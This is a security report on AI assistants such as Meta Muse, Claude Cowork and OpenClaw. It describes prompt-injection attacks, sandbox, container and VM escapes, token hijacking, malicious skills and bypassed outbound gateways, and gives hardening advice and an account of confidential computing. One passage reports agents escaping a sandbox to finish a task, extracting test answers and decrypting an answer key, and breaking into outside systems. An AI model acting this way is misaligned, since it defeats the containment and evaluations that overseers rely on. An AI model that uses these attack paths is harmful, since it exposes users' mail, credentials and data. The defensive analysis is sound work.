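The table applies the vendors' descriptions to the four steps of the attack on the electricity comparison, assuming that each layer works as its vendor claims.

| Layer | Opens the page | Accepts the request | Fetches the bills | Submits the form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VM, microVM or container | No | No | No | No |
| Injection classifiers | No | Can stop it if they recognise the text | No | No |
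| Outbound link rules | Can stop it if they refuse the site | No | No | Can stop it if they refuse the destination |
| Credential broker | No | No | No | No |
| Muse's Sentinel | Can stop it if no policy permits the site | No | Can stop it if the user has limited mail access | Can stop it if a policy refuses it or the user does |
| Policy Guardian | No | No | No | Only if the assistant sends the bills with a command or script |
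| Action Safety Agent | No | No | No | Can stop it if it treats the form as a consequential action |
| User takeover | No | No | Only if the mailbox still requires a sign-in | Only if the site requires an account |

The isolation and the broker have a row of "No" because this attack works without escaping the machine or stealing a password. The assistant uses a mailbox the user connected and a browser it needs for the comparison. Fetching the bills is particularly hard to block because the user asked the assistant to look at them.

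The form is therefore the last good opportunity to intervene. A gateway that checks only the destination may not distinguish this site from any other comparison site. The Action Safety Agent also compares the details of an action with the user's original request, so it could detect that twelve full bills are far more than a quotation requires. But Google also wants Gemini to carry out routine research without interrupting the user, and its description doesn't make clear whether filling in a quotation form counts as research or as an action that needs confirmation.

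The result changes if the hidden text tells the assistant to download a program and search the machine for passwords. Policy Guardian could block the command. If the program ran anyway, a broker would keep the real mailbox token out of the agent's files, and the container and the VM would separate the program from the credential store and from other users.

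## How isolated assistants have been broken into

The attack on the tariff comparison works without breaking any of the barriers around the assistant, but researchers have also broken the barriers themselves, mostly through ordinary software flaws. Many of the 2026 cases involve Meta's Muse, probably in part because Meta pays people to look for flaws in it. According to eWEEK, Meta's bounty programme for Muse had paid about $1.2 million by early November for 64 valid findings, out of more than 630 submissions.

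### A web page that took over a Muse machine

On 20 November 2026, the security company NebuSec published an attack on Muse that started from one web page and gained full control of a user's VM. It was a laboratory demonstration and affected no real users. Sentinel and the credential store run on the same VM as Muse's agent but outside its container. The researchers had to defeat the browser, Sentinel and the container in turn.

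Muse uses Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome and Edge are based, to turn web pages into PDFs. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Meta Muse* that a flaw in Chromium let a prepared page run the researchers' code in the container when Muse exported it. In the tariff task, the user might ask for a PDF of the cheapest offer, and the export alone could start the attack.

The code runs whether or not the model obeys anything on the page, so this is not a prompt injection. Training the model to ignore a stranger's instructions would not help, and a classifier for such instructions might find none.

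The researchers could now read the agent's files. Such files can include memory files, agent logs and SSH key files, which programmers use to log in to other computers. James found all three in the archive he had Muse export in September.

To steal the data, the researchers still had to get it past Sentinel, which should have blocked the transfer or prompted the user for approval. But Sentinel misclassified certain outgoing requests, so the user's conversation history and stored memories went to an outside server without a prompt.

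TechRadar reports that the researchers could also change what the user had told Muse to remember. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads any injection in its stored memory each time it starts, so a false memory could keep affecting Muse even after Meta had patched the flaw that let an attacker plant it.

The container still kept the researchers away from the user's credentials. They escaped it through a flaw in the Linux kernel, which the container shares with the rest of the VM, and gained root access to the whole machine. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), this gave them access to the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel itself. Their traffic could then bypass Sentinel.

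NebuSec did not show that it could get out of the VM and reach Meta's underlying server or another user's machine, though that doesn't prove such access was impossible.

NebuSec reported the flaws to Meta and says Meta fixed them all before publication. Meta has not confirmed this publicly. TechRadar found no reports of criminals using the flaws, but The Hacker News notes that NebuSec doesn't say in its write-up whether anyone accessed user data before the fixes.

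NebuSec (Nebula Security) has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes an automated system for finding exploitable flaws on its news feed. TechRadar reports that the company also used an automated framework to develop its kernel attacks. If such tools work well, an attacker may need less expert labour than before to escape a container.

### Why one kernel flaw exposed so much

Cornelißen points out that Muse's design closely follows the usual advice for building agents, which is to use a sandbox, separate credentials and controlled outbound access. The researchers defeated each layer individually, and no layer made up for the failure of the one before it.

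NebuSec says each control worked as designed. That is hard to reconcile with Sentinel's misclassification of requests, but it is more plausible for the container, because a container can't protect against a flaw in the kernel it shares. Meta had also placed the credentials and the gateway on that kernel, so the researchers didn't have to break into them separately once they controlled the kernel.

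Cornelißen suggests placing the control on outbound traffic outside the machine, where it is harder to bypass. This would have limited what an attacker with root access could send out, but it would not have protected the chats and memories, because Sentinel let those through before the kernel attack. For credentials stored in the VM, he recommends short lifetimes, few permissions and access only to the accounts the agent needs.

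Anthropic's design for the local version of Claude Cowork partly follows the same principle. The agent runs in a VM with six main isolation mechanisms. Two operate outside the VM's kernel and would keep working if the agent gained root access inside the VM. The other four depend on that kernel, so Anthropic keeps them simple.

However, developers can't always move a check outside the VM. The proxy that fixed the Cowork leak has to run inside, where an attacker with root access could presumably bypass it.

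### Whether the VM itself can fail

The VM stopped NebuSec in November, but Meta's engineers had found ways out of it several weeks before the product's launch in September. UNN quotes an internal message about a "sudden surge in reports of KVM escapes" (KVM is the part of Linux that runs the VMs). At least one flaw could have let an ordinary Muse user reach confidential Meta databases. Each user has a VM, so an attacker could have started from their own without hijacking anyone's assistant.

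Punto Informatico's *Muse usciva dalla macchina virtuale prima del lancio* reports that one of the flaws was Januscape. Several teams worked nights and weekends on repairs, and the problem was serious enough to reach Mark Zuckerberg.

A single anonymous source at Meta told 404 Media that the company had rushed out a poorly thought-out solution to avoid delaying the launch, and that many leading engineers considered a major data breach inevitable. A Meta spokesperson said the company was proud of its work on security and had improved Muse through internal tests and the bounty programme. Meta now offers $300,000, its highest listed reward, for an escape from the VM.

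The company Accomplish AI reported an escape from Claude Cowork's local VM. According to tbreak, which draws on a Firstpost article about the research, Cowork exploited a Linux kernel flaw and could then read and write files on the user's Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. A kernel flaw inside a VM normally gives an attacker control of that VM only, so the attack presumably also used some connection between the VM and the Mac. Anthropic described the VM as having access to only two folders, which doesn't explain how the agent could have reached the keys.

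Data could also reach the wrong user without anything escaping an isolated machine if the service mixed up accounts. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters report based on more than two dozen internal Meta posts. One employee received two bank balances although he had never told Muse about any bank account. Others got messages about childcare requests and product orders that were not theirs.

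Meta called these isolated incidents and said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, meaning the model had invented the details. An employee can't tell an invented balance from a stranger's real one, so the posts are weak evidence of a leak between accounts. Meta could settle the question by comparing the figures with its users' connected accounts, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

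### Attacks through the user's own devices

Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher formerly at NASA and the US National Security Agency, hijacked Muse through its Mac app, without breaking into its cloud machine. Meta had released the app on 17 September. With the user's permission, it reads local files, messages, notes and calendars, and it keeps running after the user closes the window.

Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Wardle disclosed the zero-day flaw in Muse four days after the release. Malware already running on the Mac could use an undocumented setting to capture the token that controls the agent, without any special permission from the operating system. In his demonstration, Wardle used the hijacked session to find a linked iPhone's location and start a Bluetooth scan on the phone.

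The cloud protections remained intact but helped little, because the agent treats orders from anyone with the app's token as the user's own.

Meta removed the setting within a day. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that the flaw couldn't be exploited remotely, since the malware had to be on the Mac first. Wardle confirmed the fix but pointed out that a criminal could trick the user into pasting a command that starts the malware. Both are right. The need to get malware onto the Mac makes the attack harder, but it is still possible because users do fall for such tricks.

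eWEEK reports two further flaws in Muse's apps. On Android, a malicious app could load an attacker's page into a privileged part of the Muse app and possibly obtain its credentials. On the Mac, an attacker with access to the computer could misuse the automatic updates to run code with the app's rights. Meta paid $50,000 for the first report and $1,000 for the second, and says it has corrected both.

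A phone can also give Muse data that the user never meant to connect. A Meta employee told colleagues that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on the messaging app Signal. Another employee found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but a notification can show the text after the phone has decrypted it. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute to reproduce the access. Meta maintains that Muse can access other apps only with explicit permission.

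### Trusted requests and ignored warnings

Meta paid its largest bounty for Muse, $300,000, for a flaw in how a service identified requests from a local proxy. The service relied on a header, a labelled line in a web request. When Meta moved the system, it added another proxy, and requests from outside began to carry the same header. An outside researcher could therefore read access tokens and conversations on the VMs that Meta's staff used for testing, without involving the model or escaping from a sandbox.

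The researcher found this about four months before the launch. Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw and stopped automatically trusting local requests. eWEEK notes that Meta hasn't disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens gave access to or whether it revoked them.

Another researcher found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's VM, including emails and files (Reuters summary of 25 September, in The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*). Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2, the third-highest of five levels. It later lowered the rating to SEV-3 and said the first had been a mistake, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*.

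To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to trick the user into asking Muse to summarise or otherwise process a link to a hostile page. The user then had to press "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta responded by making its warnings about malicious sites more prominent. If the warnings appear rarely, users may give them more attention than routine prompts, but the fix still depends on the user refusing permission.

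In a separate case, a hostile page imitated the messages of Muse's own browsing tool and got the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Meta paid $90,000 for the report and says its classifiers now detect the original attack and 100 variations. No outsider has confirmed this, and Meta hasn't published their false alarm rate. Detecting variations of one attack is also limited evidence that the classifiers would detect a different kind.

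Researchers at Salt Labs used a single email to get around the guardrails of the AI agent Manus, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*.

### What went wrong in Anthropic's products

Like Meta, Anthropic trusted local input too readily. It let Claude Code run commands from a project's settings before the user had agreed. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer as cautiously as requests from the internet.

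Another weak point in Claude Code's sandbox is that a privileged program outside it decides for each command whether to apply the limits. A persuasive injection or a careless approval can therefore lead that program to run a command without them. In Anthropic's first version of Cowork, the entire agent ran inside the VM, so nothing outside could grant an exception.

While investigating Anthropic's phishing exercise, in which Claude Code leaked cloud credentials, staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack, then realised that some of the company's agents read Slack and might follow it. They added a unique string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. Other companies could easily make the same mistake when they discuss an attack by email or in a shared document.

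Anthropic has seen Claude escape from a sandbox to finish a user's task. In other cases, Claude searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, or recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) reports that agents from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026, with no attacker directing them. Isolation must therefore not rely on the agent's cooperation.

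### The cases compared

In the table, "none reported" means the published accounts don't identify a barrier that stopped the attack. Other barriers may still have worked.

| Case | Entry point | Barrier that failed | Data within reach | Barrier that held | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, NebuSec's attack | Web page that Muse exports as a PDF | Browser, Sentinel and container | Chats, memories, files and credentials | The user's VM | Patches, according to NebuSec |
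| Muse, VM bounty report | Link that the user asks Muse to process | The user's decision at a warning | Emails and files in the VM | None reported | More prominent warnings |
| Muse's Mac app | Malware on the Mac | Protection of the app's token | Control of the agent, including a linked iPhone's location | Muse's cloud protections | Removal of the setting |
| Muse's test machines | Request from outside | Authentication check | Staff conversations and tokens | None reported | Shutdown of the service and a corrected check |
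| Muse before launch | A user's own VM | The VM | Meta's internal databases | None reported | Patches before launch |
| Claude Cowork on a Mac | Code inside the VM | The VM's kernel and its separation from the Mac | SSH keys and cloud credentials | None reported | Kernel patch; cloud machines by default |
| Claude Code at start-up | Settings file in a project folder | Trust prompt, which came too late | Whatever the programmer's account can open | None reported | No project settings before the user agrees |
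| Claude Code, phishing exercise | Prompt that an employee pasted | The model's judgement | Amazon cloud credentials | None reported | Anthropic recommends limits on network and file access |

Some repairs block more attacks than others. Anthropic's fix delays all project settings until the user agrees, so it also blocked similar attacks that nobody had reported yet. A patch for one browser or kernel flaw stops only attacks that use that flaw. Meta hasn't commented publicly on NebuSec's work, so outsiders can't tell whether Sentinel and the credential store still share a kernel with the agent. If they do, another kernel flaw could expose them again.

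## Hosting the assistant yourself or leaving it to a company

Muse's users can't inspect how Meta has set up their virtual machines or move their credentials somewhere safer. Anyone who runs OpenClaw can read its source code, choose the machine it runs on and decide which sites it can contact. But they have to do the maintenance that Meta, Google and OpenAI do for their customers.

| Question | OpenClaw on the user's own machine | Muse on Meta's machine |
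|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data? | The user, anyone who breaks in, and the model's provider for whatever the assistant sends it | The user, anyone who breaks in, and technically Meta |
| Who patches the system? | The user | Meta |
| Who sets the network rules? | The user, who can block any destination | Meta, though the user can grant or refuse permissions |

If the user rents a server for OpenClaw, the company that owns the server could technically read the data too. OpenClaw can also work with a model on the user's own computer, and then no AI company receives the text. But most home computers can run only small models, and for any assistant that has tools, OpenClaw recommends modern models trained to resist injected instructions.

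### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw's central program, which it calls the Gateway, receives the user's messages, holds the settings and starts the tools. This report calls it the control server to avoid confusion with an outbound gateway. The user operates it through a control panel in the browser. If the control server accepts connections from the internet without a proper login, a stranger can give the assistant orders.

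Many users have left OpenClaw exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* cites a February 2026 warning from the company SecurityScorecard about tens of thousands of misconfigured copies on the public internet. A month later, SOUL.md, a newsletter about OpenClaw, put the number at 40,000 in *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026). The two counts are compatible, but neither shows how many copies would have accepted commands from a stranger or how many were taken over by criminals.

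Keeping the control server off the internet doesn't fully protect it, because a browser on the same machine can still connect to it. The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026) describes how a hostile page could exploit this. A script on the page could open a WebSocket, a lasting two-way connection that browsers don't block between sites as they do ordinary requests. It could then guess the password any number of times, because OpenClaw didn't limit attempts from the same computer. Once it had the password, it could register itself as a trusted device, which OpenClaw approved without asking the user, and give the attacker full control of the assistant.

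An earlier flaw, described in the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, let a page steal the control panel's stored login token. The table lists these two flaws and two others from early 2026.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Token theft | Use a hostile page to obtain the login token and run commands | 2026.1.29 |
| Log poisoning | Write text into logs that the assistant reads when it looks for faults | 2026.2.13 |
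| ClawJacked | Guess the password from a hostile page and take control | 2026.2.25 |
| Trusted proxy | Use a hostile page to connect through a proxy that OpenClaw trusts | 2026.3.11 |

OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked in less than 24 hours, but a quick fix protects only users who install it.

By the end of April, researchers had filed 1,309 security reports in less than four months, according to OpenClaw. The project published 535 as genuine, almost five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports labelled critical, it published 14. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, complains that many reports describe normal behaviour, such as an agent being able to run commands. That is plausible, though his own project decides which reports are valid.

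OpenClaw can run the assistant's tools in a sandbox, but this was off by default in May 2026, according to *Sandboxing* in its official documentation. Without the sandbox, commands run directly on the user's machine. OpenClaw mentioned no change to this default when it announced version 2.0 in August. Users can check their own setting with `openclaw sandbox explain`.

*Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February 2026, reports serious failures in six OpenClaw assistants that twenty researchers attacked for two weeks. Steinberger objects that the researchers gave the assistants administrator rights, disabled the safeguards and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. If his account is accurate, the first two points are fair criticism. His point about the sandbox is weak, because ordinary users didn't get one by default either.

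### The Trail of Bits audit

The security firm Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw through a programme that OpenAI runs with the firm. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), AI models in the programme help search for flaws and security engineers review the findings. OpenAI employs Steinberger and supports OpenClaw, so the audit wasn't fully independent of the project's backers.

The audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written digest of OpenClaw's announcement. Two were high severity, 16 medium and six low, and none were critical. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the latter from a release line with longer support.

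Several flaws concerned permissions. OpenClaw sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another, or lost track of a restriction when a request passed through several steps. The audit also led to a change in how long-running tasks should work, so that a task already under way loses access to the mailbox as soon as the user withdraws permission.

The code audit produced no critical findings, which is encouraging, but an audit can't correct a user's settings. Version 2.0 also contained about half of all the contributions ever merged into OpenClaw, so much of its code had seen little use.

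### How many skills are malicious

Cisco examined a skill called "What Would Elon Do?", which someone had manipulated to the top of OpenClaw's popularity ranking. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, a page on an unofficial site, reports that the skill secretly sent data to an attacker's server and used prompt injection to bypass the assistant's safety rules.

Surveys of larger collections seem to conflict because they measure different things. ClawDocs reports that the security company Snyk found flaws in about 37 per cent of 3,984 skills from two registries. ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities* covers about 2,890 popular skills. Both percentages include carelessly written skills that were not meant to do harm.

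ClawSecure also found signs of a malware campaign called ClawHavoc in 539 skills, about 19 per cent of its sample. This is closer to a count of malicious skills, but resembling malware doesn't prove that a skill is malicious, and ClawSecure was promoting its own scanner. Automatic scanners also make mistakes. In one month, OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills its scanner had wrongly flagged. The available figures therefore don't support a single total for malicious skills, but they show that popularity is a poor reason to trust a skill.

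### A safer way to run OpenClaw

The set-up below limits what a hijacked assistant can read, where it can send data and how much the user could lose. The first three steps should be in place before the user connects any account.

1. Install OpenClaw in its own virtual machine, under an account without administrator rights, and turn on the sandbox for every session. The assistant then can't search the user's laptop for documents or saved passwords. By default, commands in OpenClaw's Docker sandbox also have no network connection. However, the control server runs outside the sandbox, as does any tool the user has exempted, so the VM should hold only files that the assistant needs.

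2. Let the control server accept connections only from the VM itself, a setting OpenClaw calls "loopback", and protect it with a long random token. This keeps out strangers who scan the internet. For access from elsewhere, the user can set up an encrypted tunnel and close it afterwards. A reverse proxy, which passes outside connections on to the control server, is riskier because a wrong setting can bypass the login, as Tenable warns. The assistant should also accept chat messages only from approved senders. Hostile pages remain a danger, so its browser should run in a sandbox container, where "localhost" means the container and not the VM.

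3. Block all outgoing connections except those the assistant needs, using a firewall outside the VM. A hijacked assistant could switch off a firewall inside the VM if it gained administrator rights. The rules should also block the home network, where the assistant might otherwise reach a printer or camera. Permitted sites can still pass data to an attacker, as in the Claude Cowork leak.

4. Create separate accounts for the assistant. For the electricity comparison, a separate mailbox containing only the twelve bills would limit a thief to those bills. The identity company Auth0 also recommends giving the assistant its own credentials and no personal accounts. The assistant could still send convincing messages from its own address.

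5. Give each token the fewest rights that the task requires, an early expiry date and, for paid services, a spending limit. A token that can only read the new mailbox can't delete anything or write to the user's contacts. Until a token expires or the user cancels it, a hijacked assistant can still do whatever the token permits.

6. Install few skills, read them first and don't let them update automatically. OpenClaw has VirusTotal, NVIDIA and Tencent scan skills on ClawHub, which helps but can't replace reading them. A skill can change after its first check: ClawSecure recorded 661 code changes in the skills it monitors, though many were probably harmless. Even an unchanged skill may fetch new instructions from a website.

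7. Keep encrypted backups of the VM where the assistant can't reach them, and test whether they work. They allow recovery if the assistant deletes files or stores false information in its memory. They also help after a faulty update or a mistake in the settings. In one of OpenClaw's remote sandbox modes, for example, recreating the sandbox deletes the only current copy of the working files. A backup can't undo a theft, and one made after an attack may contain the attacker's false memories.

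Searching for the best tariff takes more work with this set-up than with Muse, because the user has to approve each new supplier's site.

The user also has to keep the system up to date. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw published 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days. Anyone who doesn't need new features is probably better off with the release line that has longer support, but still needs to install its security fixes promptly.

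The security company CertiK compares running such an assistant to managing an employee with special privileges. It advises people without technical knowledge to wait for a more mature version of OpenClaw before giving it broad access to their accounts.

Each installation should also serve only one person, or people who trust each other completely. OpenClaw doesn't claim to protect users of the same control server from one another. United Nations University warns that a shared installation with default settings exposes one person's conversations, files and keys to another. A family that wants privacy between its members therefore needs separate installations with separate credentials.

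### What leaves the company's virtual machine

When a company hosts the assistant, the user's files may stay on one VM while parts of their contents go elsewhere. Sheasha says that Muse sends "limited data" out of the VM for inference (running the model to produce its next reply or tool call) and telemetry (technical reports, typically about errors, speed and use).

"Limited" can still cover very private text, because the contents of any bill the assistant reads must reach the servers that run the model. OpenClaw users who pick a commercial model also send this kind of text to an AI company, but they can choose which company.

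Meta says it doesn't share data from the VM with its advertising systems, but it may use data from Muse to train its models unless the user opts out. It is safer to opt out before connecting a mailbox, because opting out later may not undo training that has already happened.

Meta's policies forbid staff from looking inside a user's VM. But David Singleton, a vice president at Meta, has acknowledged that the company technically could, SiliconANGLE reports. A policy works only while employees follow it and the company keeps it. It doesn't stop a criminal who takes over an administrator's account, and a court could order the company to hand over data it can read. A technical barrier would protect the data in these cases too, if nobody at the company could remove it.

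### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to build such a barrier into the hardware. An ordinary VM protects the host machine from the software inside, but the host's operator can still read the VM's memory. Here, the VM runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the processor protects. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation. An administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data.

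Encryption alone doesn't tell users which software is running in the protected area. The company could have installed a version that secretly sends it a copy of everything. Remote attestation addresses this problem as follows:

1. As the VM starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software produces a different hash.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that is unique to the chip and that the manufacturer vouches for.
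3. The user's app checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version that outside experts have examined.
4. If both are correct, the app opens an encrypted connection to the VM and sends the private data or the key that unlocks it.

Users still have to trust the processor's manufacturer, the app on their phone and the people who examined the software.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

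Meta uses confidential computing to summarise WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm's audit before launch found several flaws that broke the system's privacy protection. Meta has since patched them. According to a summary on the blog zabuqasem, the audit found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, and Meta resolved 16 before launch.

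Several of the flaws were gaps in attestation. The system loaded some settings after the hardware had computed the hash, so someone could have used those settings to insert code without changing the hash. The hash also left out tables that describe the machine's hardware. A malicious host could have added a fake device to those tables and used it to read the protected memory.

In another case, the system accepted the firmware's own report of how up to date it was, so an old, vulnerable version could have passed as a patched one. Finally, the app didn't require a fresh attestation for each connection. An attacker who stole the connection keys once could have reused them indefinitely to impersonate the genuine system.

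Outside reviews have limits as well. NCC Group (2025), which examined the same WhatsApp feature, didn't review the companies the system depends on, including Cloudflare and the chip makers AMD and NVIDIA. It also warned that the launched code might differ from the code it had seen. Memory encryption doesn't cover the disk, which needs its own protection. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* lists flaws the firm disclosed in disk encryption for confidential VMs.

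Even without such flaws, confidential computing wouldn't stop the attack on the tariff comparison. The assistant needs readable data to do its work, so a hijacked assistant inside the protected area can read the bills and send them out. The flaws that NebuSec used against Muse's browser, container and outbound gateway could also exist in an encrypted VM.

### Muse Confidential VM

Meta plans to offer this protection for Muse. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (September 2026) reported that Muse Confidential VM would arrive "later this year". According to *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, Meta recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, to design it. Meta also promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but gave no dates.

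WIRED, which saw a draft of the technical description, reports that users would keep the access keys on their own devices. Selected security firms would get the source code for regular audits, and Meta would publish the finished programs that run on the VM. Outsiders could then check whether the software on Meta's machines matches the version they have examined.

The service wasn't part of Muse's launch, and the published accounts of the plan mention neither a later release nor a completed audit. As of early December, users should therefore assume that company policy, not encryption, keeps Meta's staff out of their VM. Meta updated *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) in October, but that document and the two audits cover WhatsApp, not Muse.

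The available descriptions also don't specify whether the new protection will cover the servers that run the model. If it doesn't, Meta could still read whatever the assistant sends to those servers, even without access to the VM.

### Who should choose which

For someone who rarely installs updates, the main danger is probably a criminal who scans the internet for old flaws and careless settings. A hosted assistant suits this person better, because the company can patch every machine without waiting for its customers. But the company's mistakes can affect many users at once. Muse's flaws before launch, for example, could have exposed Meta's internal databases.

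A lawyer or journalist may worry more about what the company can read. They can avoid sending confidential text to an AI company by running OpenClaw with a local model on their own hardware. This makes sense only if they or someone they trust can maintain the machine and a smaller model is good enough for the work. They would also need stricter network rules, since a smaller model may be easier to hijack.

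Self-hosting also suits technically skilled users whose assistant needs only a few known sites, for example to download one supplier's bills every month. They can block everything else with little loss. People who want an assistant to compare unfamiliar shops and book restaurants would constantly have to approve new sites, and many would eventually open the firewall completely. For them, a hosted assistant that uses a separate mailbox is likely to be safer than a home installation with its protections switched off.
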